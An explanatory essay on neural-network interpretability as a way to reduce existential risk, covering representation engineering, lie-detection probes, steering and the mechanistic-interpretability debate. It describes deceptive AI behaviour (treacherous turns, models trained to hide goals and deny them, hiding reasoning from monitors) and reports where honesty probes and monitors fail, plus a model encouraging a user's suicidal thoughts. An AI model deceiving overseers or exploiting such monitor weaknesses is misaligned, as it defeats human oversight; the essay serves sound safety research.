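# Transparency and interpretability of neural networks as a way to reduce existential risk from AI

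## Why Hendrycks and Mazeika count transparency among the ways to reduce existential risk

Transparency researchers try to find out how artificial neural networks work inside and to explain it in terms people can understand. Most researchers call this work interpretability. Some of the interest in it is commercial, since a hospital, for example, has reason to hesitate to use a system whose decisions nobody can check. Interest also comes from concern about existential risks (x-risks), which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Some researchers think advanced AI could pose such a risk, and they hope that examining the inside of a dangerous system would show that it is dangerous before it does irreversible harm.

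### Why a trained network is opaque

A conventional program consists of instructions that one programmer wrote and another can read. A neural network contains no written rules for its task. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. For a unit with two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and an offset b, a common form is

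a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, which stay the same once training ends, while the activations change with every input.

An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the network's parameters. Training usually starts from random values. The algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over a vast number of examples, and at each step it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares the researchers' role to that of a gardener growing a tomato plant. Training produces a very long list of numbers that together perform the task. SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026) estimates that the parameters of a 200-billion-parameter language model, printed in 14-point type, would cover about 46 square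 miles, roughly the area of San Francisco.

A model's developer can read every parameter and record every activation. Quanta Magazine points out that a neuroscientist would envy such data. But the numbers are unlabelled, and even someone who had all of them could not work out what the model will do with a new prompt. Developers mostly find out by running it. The International AI Safety Report, in a passage that Computer Weekly quoted in 2026, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as often difficult to predict "even for developers".

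### Transparency as a form of monitoring

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, treated this opacity as a safety problem. Dan Hendrycks was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mantas Mazeika at the University of Illinois. They wrote the paper as a guide for researchers who want to judge how their own work bears on existential risk from AI, and they took much of its vocabulary from the safety engineering of older industries. They begin with a notional equation:

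Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here means how severe and widespread a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with the danger, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's example, the owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from populated areas, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

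Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide AI safety research into four areas according to the factor each one reduces:

- Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, which lowers vulnerability.
- Monitoring research identifies hazards, such as malicious use, hidden functions or goals that nobody intended, which lowers exposure.
- Alignment research makes the models themselves less hazardous, for instance less dishonest or less inclined to seek power.
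- Systemic safety research deals with a model's surroundings, including cyberdefence and the quality of political decisions, and can lower all three factors.

Transparency is a part of monitoring. Looking inside a model lets its operators learn of a danger and withhold the model from release or cut off its access to whatever it might damage, though the model itself remains as dangerous as before. The operators have to learn of the danger before an accident happens. In an extended version of the equation, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide risk by the ability to cope with an accident. They remark that this ability may be zero after a loss of control over a strong AI system, in which case a warning that late would be useless.

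The paper's short entry on transparency gives three uses for it. Transparency tools could help detect deception. A model might behave well while people can correct it and pursue other goals once they no longer can, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Ordinary testing is weak against this because such a model would behave well during tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare such a model to Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during monitoring. Transparency tools might also reveal emergent capabilities, which a model's designers did not anticipate and which may otherwise be discovered only after release. Finally, a better general understanding of strong systems could help people direct them and foresee how they will fail.

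Hendrycks and Mazeika qualify all of these claims with "could" and "may". Later in the appendix, they match each hazard with research that might reduce it, and they mention transparency only under emergent functionality. For deception, they list other work, including research on trojans and honest AI, which have their own entries. Trojan research looks for hidden functions that make a model misbehave only when a specific trigger appears. Honest AI research tries to determine what a model holds to be true and to build models that output only that.

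The paper sets a demanding standard for transparency. The right tools would let a person predict how a model would behave in various situations without testing it. An explanation that only fits what the model has already done would not meet this standard.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran an experiment close to this test. They had an AI investigator search a model's replies for surprising behaviour and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 replies. A second AI, the predictor, then read an original exchange and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The predictor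 had only the text in some runs, and in others could also consult a tool that describes the model's activations in words, up to five times.

None of the three tools in the study improved the predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three model families. Both the thing edited and the behaviour in question usually appeared in the tools' output, but the causal link between them almost never did. This is fairly direct evidence that current tools of this kind fall short of the 2022 standard for everyday behaviour, though the predictor was an AI agent rather than a person. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded methods that alter a model's activations, because using one would be close to running the test itself, and they acknowledge that some outcomes may be impossible to predict without trying them.

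### What the ratings imply for one more researcher

Hendrycks and Mazeika rate twelve research problems from one to three dots on three factors. Importance is how much risk substantial progress would remove, neglectedness is how little researchers have explored the problem, and tractability is how much progress additional resources would probably bring. Transparency is the only problem on the list with three dots for importance and one each for neglectedness and tractability.

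| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Trojans | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The ratings are meant to estimate how much the next researcher or grant would add. Many people already work on transparency, so a newcomer will probably repeat some of what others are doing. Even original work is likely to yield little if the problem resists effort in general. By these ratings, the same person would reduce more risk by working on honest AI, although solving either problem would be equally valuable. The argument is weaker for someone with a new method, because the low tractability rating reflects the record of the old ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the ratings rough estimates and expect them to change.

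*Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), a companion post, explains the marks. It rates importance high because models would be far more controllable if people could intuitively understand what they were doing. It rates neglectedness low because the field had a large community and ample money from many funders, some of it drawn by the commercial drawbacks of "black boxes" in areas such as medicine. On tractability, it says that the field had struggled throughout its existence to find a solid line of attack and had missed goals it set for itself, such as using transparency tools to find special functionality that another person had implanted in a model. That task should be easier than finding functionality that nobody planted, because whoever planted it knows the right answer.

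Hendrycks had acted on a similar judgement the year before. In a comment in the Alignment Newsletter on an earlier list of safety problems, Hendrycks explained that its authors had chosen narrower, more tractable and more neglected problems, such as making models honest and detecting emergent functionality, over a broad call for "interpretability".

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a fifteen-item questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, for judging a single paper. Eight items cover how the work might make future systems safer, including which hazards it reduces and how fragile its findings are. Six cover whether it also makes AI more capable in general, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality. The last item leaves room for doubts and clarifications.

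### Criticisms of the field as a whole

The companion post also lists criticisms of each research area, including many of transparency. Woodside and Hendrycks write that they "don't necessarily agree with all of the critiques" and include them mainly out of epistemic humility.

Critics complain that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, put several tens of millions of dollars into the subject without solid results. The sum is plausible. DARPA's programme on explainable AI ran from 2017 to 2021 with about a dozen teams, and Charles River Analytics, which led one of them, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million. But the programme was meant to help the users of AI systems, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to trust a recommendation. A poor return on that investment would therefore be weak evidence about the prospects of research into deceptive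 models.

Critics also objected that transparency had no metrics, whereas progress in machine learning depends on them and trojan detection already had some. This objection is weaker now that *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an AI investigator can identify hidden behaviours in language models. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and each trained not to confess when asked. The investigator examines a model and submits up to ten guesses, and the score is the share of runs in which one of them is right. The investigator succeeded about 37 percent of the time with conversation alone and more than 50 percent of the time with the best tools, which have another model write a wide variety of prompts and do not look inside the model under examination.

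Tools that use the model's internals gave mixed results, but some did very well. The activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised the detection of a covert bias against AI regulation from 0 to 88 percent in one group of models. So the field can now measure its progress, and it sometimes reaches the goal that Woodside and Hendrycks said it had missed. Karvonen and colleagues give a reason for caution about such successes. The kind of narrow training that implants a behaviour tends to leave concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, and these are easy to notice. Behaviour that arises in normal training leaves no such concepts, and the same sorts of tools did not help with it.

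Another criticism is that interpretability is a "god of the gaps" field, a phrase that comes from the habit of invoking God wherever science lacks an explanation. Whenever researchers do not know how to achieve a goal for their models, someone supposes that interpretability will provide the way. The criticism is fair when applied to a general promise that understanding models will help. It applies less to a claim that a particular tool will find a particular kind of hidden behaviour, because that claim can be publicly shown to be false.

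Critics also ask why people worried about deception or trojans should not simply build detectors for them, perhaps using AI systems to sift the data. Of the criticisms, this one is most consistent with the 2022 ratings and with Hendrycks's earlier choice of problems. But a detector has to target something specific, and emergent capabilities are by definition ones that nobody anticipated, so detecting them might still require a broader understanding. The direct approach can also involve looking inside the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves suggest that research on honesty might proceed by analysing a model's internal representations.

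The remaining objections are that the goal is out of reach. Models have become more opaque as they have improved, and critics doubt that research will reverse such a long trend. They also point out that humans cannot say how they recognise what is in an image and invent explanations when asked, and that a less intelligent person cannot reliably predict a more intelligent one. Some add that no one can understand a complex system by studying its parts. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will ever understand an advanced model completely, but monitoring does not require complete understanding. It could rely, for instance, on a reliable sign that a model's output contradicts what it internally represents as true. The comparison with humans is also less discouraging because researchers can record every activation in a network, whereas no one can record every neuron in a living human brain.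 As Quanta Magazine notes, researchers can also change the activations and see what happens.

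## Representation engineering: reading and changing concepts inside a model

Researchers can look for signs of dishonesty in a model's activations without first working out what every part of the network does. Zou, Phan and colleagues developed this approach in *Representation Engineering* (2023). Representation engineering (RepE) consists of finding the pattern of activations that accompanies a concept such as honesty (reading) and altering that pattern to change the model's behaviour (control).

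### The case for working from the top down

Zou and colleagues draw their argument from a dispute in cognitive neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains thought by the connections between individual neurons. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. They say the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms but been less successful with complex phenomena, where the Hopfieldian view has shown more promise. They think mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model from its parts, shares the Sherringtonian view's weakness.

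Proponents of representation engineering accept that neurons produce everything a network does. In principle, someone could also derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a computer program from its machine code, but that is rarely a useful way to study either. Honesty may likewise be easier to see in a pattern across thousands of neurons than in any one of them. Proponents apply the same argument to controlling a network, since changing one small part of a complex system often has scattered and unexpected effects elsewhere, and safety engineers commonly work from the top down instead.

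Zou and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers removed whole layers from image-recognition networks and found that the networks still worked surprisingly well. Later studies found something similar in language models. These results challenge the idea that a fixed chain of parts explains each behaviour, but they do not show that safety-relevant concepts have simple patterns of their own, which RepE also requires. Zou and colleagues want both top-down and bottom-up research.

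The assumption that such simple patterns exist is called the linear representation hypothesis. At each layer, the activations for a given word form a list of several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. According to the hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version, on which some concepts work like this, from a strong version, on which all of them do, and find much more support for the weak one. For example, in early systems that represented words as lists of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly "queen". But a network that plays a board game can encode the state of the board in a much more complicated way. Researchers therefore have to test each concept separately.

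### How to find a reading vector

The basic method in the 2023 paper is Linear Artificial Tomography, or LAT, which imitates the design of brain-imaging studies.

The researcher starts by writing prompts that bring out the concept to different degrees. For something the model judges, such as truthfulness, the prompt presents a question and an answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". For something the model does, such as lying, the researcher gives contrasting instructions. In the honesty experiment, one prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a dishonest person. The same true statement followed both prompts.

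The researcher then runs the model on the prompts and records its activations. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a judgement, LAT normally uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. For an action such as lying, it uses the activations at successive tokens of the response, because the model performs the action throughout the response.

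Finally, a standard statistical technique turns the recordings into a direction. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the activations at the same layer and token under the honest and the dishonest prompt. Their difference is

d = h⁺ − h⁻

Much of what the two recordings have in common, such as the topic of the statement, cancels out. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which many such differences vary most. The technique measures variation around an average, so it would miss a direction that all the differences shared. To prevent this, Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference. The resulting direction is the reading vector, v. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. The researcher needs no labels to find the direction, but needs a few labelled examples to learn which end of it means "honest" and which layer gives the best readings.

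To read a new activation h, one takes its dot product with v:

score = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

In two dimensions, if v = (0.8, 0.6) and h = (2, 1), the score is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. A higher score indicates more of the concept.

A linear probe computes a similar weighted sum, but its weights are learned from labelled examples. A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe finds. Zou and colleagues compared several methods on pairs of scenarios in which one was more pleasant than the other. Logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, was the most accurate at telling them apart, yet strengthening or weakening its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. They therefore recommend testing the effect of adding a direction, removing it, and removing it then restoring it.

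### Changing the activations

The simplest intervention, steering, adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs, or subtracts it:

h′ = h ± αv

The number α sets the strength. In the example, adding v once gives (2.8, 1.6) and raises the score to 3.2. To remove the concept altogether, one projects it out:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / ‖v‖²) v

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, which is 1 in the example. Removing 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32) leaves (0.24, −0.32), whose score is 0.24 × 0.8 − 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.

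A reading vector shifts the model's activations the same way for every input. A contrast vector fits each input better because it is computed from that input. The researcher runs the input once with a prompt that asks for a truthful answer and once with a prompt that asks for an untruthful one, then adds the difference between the resulting activations. This more than triples the computation.

Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) avoids that running cost by building the change into the model. The researcher freezes the original weights and attaches small trainable matrices to some of them. For an input x, let x⁺ and x⁻ be the same input with the truthful and untruthful prompts, and let h be the original model's activations. The target is

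target = h(x) + α(h(x⁺) − h(x⁻))

Training reduces the distance between this target and the modified model's activations on the plain input x. As a result, the modified model produces activations further in the honest direction without any special prompt. For honesty, Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and needed only 40 to 80 training steps. They could then merge the matrices into the model's weights.

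### What the honesty experiments found

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Under the usual scoring method, which takes whichever of several answers a model rates as most probable, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat got 29.9 percent right. When Zou and colleagues instead picked the answer with the highest truthfulness score from LAT, accuracy was between 65.9 and 69.8 percent, depending on the examples used to find the direction. The activations evidently held information about the right answers that the model's usual output did not reflect.

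Much of that information was available without looking inside the model. When the researchers asked the same model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, from "very low" to "very high", it reached 59.2 percent. LAT beat this kind of prompting by 7 to 11 points in the 70-billion-parameter model and by 23 to 27 points in the 7-billion one. In the 13-billion one, LAT ranged from 1 point worse to 4 points better.

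They then steered the two smaller models towards honesty and scored them in the usual way:

| Method | 7B model, % correct | 13B model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, from 35.9% to 54.0%, came from the method that required the most computation. It was the best result on the test in 2023, and telling the model to be more truthful had not helped. But the models were weak by today's standards, and TruthfulQA measures something milder than strategic deception. A model may repeat a myth because it is common in the training text. Zou and colleagues call this dishonest if the model internally represents the myth as false, but a treacherous turn would involve hiding a goal.

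Their lie detector comes closer to that problem. Using the honesty vector, they could tell whether the model had been told to be honest or dishonest in over 90 percent of new examples. To monitor a longer answer, they added up the readings from 20 layers at each token. In one illustration, a student with a D- has thrown away the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grade. When the prompt added that the student could not afford a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and the detector responded strongly. It also responded when the model merely discussed what might happen if it lied. A similar detector for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and the researchers concede that it may not reliably track intent. In the x-risk sheet attached to the paper, they nevertheless claim "traction on deceptive alignment", the problem behind the treacherous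 turn, but a few illustrations are weak evidence for that claim.

### Steering since 2023

Steering vectors have become the most widely used RepE technique, according to *DISCO* (2025). Researchers often compute a steering vector for a concept by subtracting the model's mean activations on examples without the concept from its mean activations on examples with it.

Some of the later work tries to prevent misuse and builds on a 2023 finding about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. In the model Vicuna-13B, a harmfulness direction still separated harmful from harmless requests with over 90 percent accuracy under attacks that usually made the model comply. Zou and colleagues then pushed the activations further towards whichever side of the direction they were already on. Under a strong automated attack, refusals of harmful requests rose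 from 16 to 83 percent, while the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 98 to 92 percent.

In 2024, Zou, Hendrycks and others developed this into a training method called circuit breakers. It diverts the activations that would lead to a harmful answer, so the model stops or produces nonsense whatever prompt the attacker used. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), from an overlapping group, applied a related method to knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Training scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text and keeps those on ordinary text close to their original values. Both methods guard against malicious users rather than detect whether a model is deceiving its developers.

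Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used directions to study a model's character. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. The main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling the helpful assistant developers train a model to be. Activations tended to drift away from the assistant end when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

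Their remedy, activation capping, does nothing while the score stays above a threshold τ and raises it to τ when it falls below. For a vector of length 1, this amounts to

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · v) v

With τ = 3, the activation (2, 1) from the earlier example becomes (2.64, 1.48), which has a score of 3. Lu and colleagues report fewer harmful or bizarre responses and no loss of capabilities. However, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages.

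Steering can also have unintended effects. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness direction to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 100 percent. When Lu and colleagues pushed models far from the assistant end, the models often adopted a mystical, theatrical style. Bartoszcze and colleagues suggest that such effects may occur because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap and changing one disturbs others. The problem is common enough that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for geometric properties that predict it.

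Simpler methods may also control models better. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and that both beat every method that changes activations. However, simple directions of the kind RepE uses were best at detecting concepts. Detection matters more for a treacherous turn, since a deceptive model could ignore a prompt that asks it to be honest.

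### What a lie detector responds to

A reading vector meant to detect honesty might instead track the wording of the prompts that produced it, or something else that usually accompanies honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight existing probes for this problem, including the original RepE honesty direction. Models answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a phrenologist. The paper counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as the normal assistant.

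Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true answer as more honest than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always rates the false answer as more honest scores 0. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The Goldowsky-Dill probe is a variant of the RepE direction, trained with logistic regression.

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth conflicts with instructions |
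|---|---|---|---|
| RepE honesty direction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill variant | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When each answer follows its own prompt, a probe can separate the answers using the prompt alone. Placing both answers after the same prompt prevents this, and the Goldowsky-Dill variant then does worse than chance. The last column involves no character, so its results cannot be explained by arguing that a model playing a flat-earther is not lying. A typical prompt there asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. The RepE direction nearly always gave a higher honesty score to the wrong answer that followed the formatting instruction.

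This may be because of how Zou and colleagues built the direction. Their honesty prompts contained only true statements, so a model that stated them after being told to be dishonest was disobeying. The contrast between honesty and dishonesty was therefore also a contrast between obedience and disobedience.

von Klinski and colleagues see this as a flaw in the training data, and their own probe supports them. It is still linear, but its training examples include questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience come apart. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because they designed the data for that purpose. The 0.976 for role-play is better evidence, since the probe had seen no such characters in training. They still expect it to have other weaknesses. On the newer model Gemma 4, an existing probe passed all three of their tests for misleading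 clues and still scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Other work also suggests that the data is part of the problem. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that linear probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negative. In *RepBench*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe that most researchers evaluate RepE methods on data made for their own paper. They tried to match each of 16 concepts across separate public benchmarks by comparing activations. The right concept ranked first 20.6 percent of the time with one benchmark on each side and 33.9 percent with three, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. So the activations do carry some general information about each concept, but a single dataset captures it poorly.

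### Lies that come from training

Most of these tests use prompts to make a model say false things, but a model capable of a treacherous turn would have acquired its hidden goal in training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared the two situations.

Researchers trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version believed the user was female. It used feminine word forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. To make sure the models were lying, the researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

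They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly cleared. The Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. Their own probe, which reads activations as the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the Goldowsky-Dill probe's drop comes from its threshold for flagging a lie, because its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, and it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. It also did badly when a prompt rather than training produced the secret about gender, which suggests that this kind of lie was hard for it to detect. The follow-up probe did well in that case, so its decline is more likely due to training.

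An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did best on trained lies, at 0.82. That comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had selected lies visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues also warn that more capable models may learn to control what their reasoning reveals. In that case, an activation probe would be more valuable than the comparison suggests.

Encouragingly, all four detectors in the study tended to work better on more capable models. This result comes from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and covers only prompted lies.

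Cooney and colleagues also corrected an earlier result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and the catch rate fell to 73.2 percent after they fixed it. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, a detector with those rates would raise about 14 false alarms for every lie it caught. Such a detector could still help investigators decide where to look, but it could not justify a claim such as 95 percent confidence that a model has no hidden goal, which Cooney and colleagues consider far beyond current methods. They also did not train any model to evade the detectors, a harder test that they regard as an important next step.

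## Mechanistic interpretability: explaining a model from its parts

Researchers who build a lie detector from a reading vector or a probe must first choose the concept and collect examples of it. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers instead start with a trained network and work out what its parts represent and how they connect, hoping to find faults that nobody thought to look for. Critics doubt that anyone can do this for a large model, and some leading practitioners have recently lowered their aims.

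### The case for an "MRI for AI"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the case for interpretability to a wide audience in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models that would have a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would then retrain the model and scan it again, much as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working.

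Like Hendrycks and Mazeika, Amodei thinks that ordinary testing is weak against deceit. He compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, since the answers may be informative but nobody should rely on them. Opacity also makes the danger hard to establish. Amodei wrote that nobody had caught a model thinking in deceitful or power-hungry ways in a truly real-world setting, so the debate rested on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable.

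Amodei would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan for problems in models within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei wanted to move quickly because he thought extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

### Neurons, features and circuits

The obvious place to start is a single unit, or neuron. In early image-recognition models, researchers found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and could see that a car neuron detected wheels beneath the body. In language models, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers found that a few neurons had a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

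Their explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern across several neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts: bridges as (1, 0), rhyme as (0, 1) and Texas as (0.6, 0.8). A text about Texas alone would then produce the activations (0.6, 0.8). Someone examining the neurons one at a time would see both active and might conclude that the text was about bridges and rhyme.

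A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It has a large dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₙ, with many more entries than the original network has neurons. For each activation h, it computes how strongly each entry is present (f₁ to fₙ, none of them negative) and rebuilds the activation from those strengths and a fixed offset b:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

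In a common version, training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total weight given to dictionary entries, and λ sets their balance. In the example, with b at zero, the SAE could rebuild (0.6, 0.8) as 0.6 of bridges plus 0.8 of rhyme, at a penalty of 1.4λ, or as 1 of Texas, at a penalty of λ. Both are exact, so training favours the single entry for Texas because its penalty is smaller.

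Researchers call the dictionary entries features. An SAE doesn't name them, so a person or another AI system has to read the texts that activate a feature and work out what they have in common. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model does.

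Features that act on one another form a circuit. Amodei gives the example of asking a model "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, and then Texas and "capital" together activate Austin. The intermediate step through Texas doesn't appear in the model's answer. The model could instead have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, so researchers test for the circuit by suppressing or replacing the Texas feature. If the circuit is real, the answer should change. By April 2025 Anthropic had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

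### The objection from complex systems

Hendrycks replied the following month, with Laura Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think the word "mechanistic" wrongly suggests that a large network works like clockwork, when it is a complex system whose many weak connections together produce properties that no single component has. They recommend representation engineering instead, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking individual molecules. They add that Amodei's own comparison to an MRI supports them, because a scan shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

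They also argue that any short explanation of an advanced model must leave things out. The model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same things. The explanation will omit the edge cases that no simple rule covers, which are often where the risks arise.

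The argument about length is convincing against a complete explanation of a model, but weaker against an explanation of one action. The Dallas circuit can be described in a sentence, and nobody needs to memorize a catalogue of features that AI systems label and search. Amodei also argues that interpretability doesn't have to succeed completely to be useful, since each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems. The argument about edge cases is harder to dismiss, because a catalogue that covered nearly everything a model does could still miss an edge case such as a treacherous turn. Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most 3 percent of the total.

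Hendrycks and Hiscott think that more than a decade of interpretability research has produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model's decision. In 2020 researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set layers of the network to random values, so the maps could hardly have shown what the network had learned. In 2021 others found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different dataset. Both cases show how easily researchers can see meaning that isn't there.

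The first is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the researchers needed months to identify a group of neurons that seemed to carry out one task, and those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The complaint about labour is now weaker, because Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published in December 2025, reports that AI agents can carry out such investigations. The complaint that the explanation was only partial still stands. Nanda's team attributes this partly to the fact that when researchers disable part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what the disabled part was doing.

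The second example is DeepMind's finding that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline probe at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. But probes are well suited to detecting harmful intent, because it is a known concept for which researchers can collect labelled examples. SAEs were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. Researchers used them to discover, for example, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

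Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. This decision is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend on funding, but it does not support their claim that the returns were roughly nonexistent. Anthropic's researchers kept working on SAEs, and the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes them as "a valuable tool".

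### Proxy tasks and evidence for a specific fault

Nanda's team had tried to reverse-engineer networks completely and was disappointed with both its own progress and other people's. It still regards that goal as one bet among several. It now calls for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers test their methods on proxy tasks, which are problems in today's models whose solution would be real evidence of progress towards making future AI safe. The team regrets spending much of 2024 judging its SAEs by the two quantities in the loss above, how accurately they rebuilt activations and how few features they used, without knowing how useful a somewhat lower error was.

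One suitable proxy task is to find a goal that someone else has hidden in a model. Another is to predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help with a similar task. The team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, including reading a model's written reasoning. It also warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that caught only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" might score very well and still miss strategic deception.

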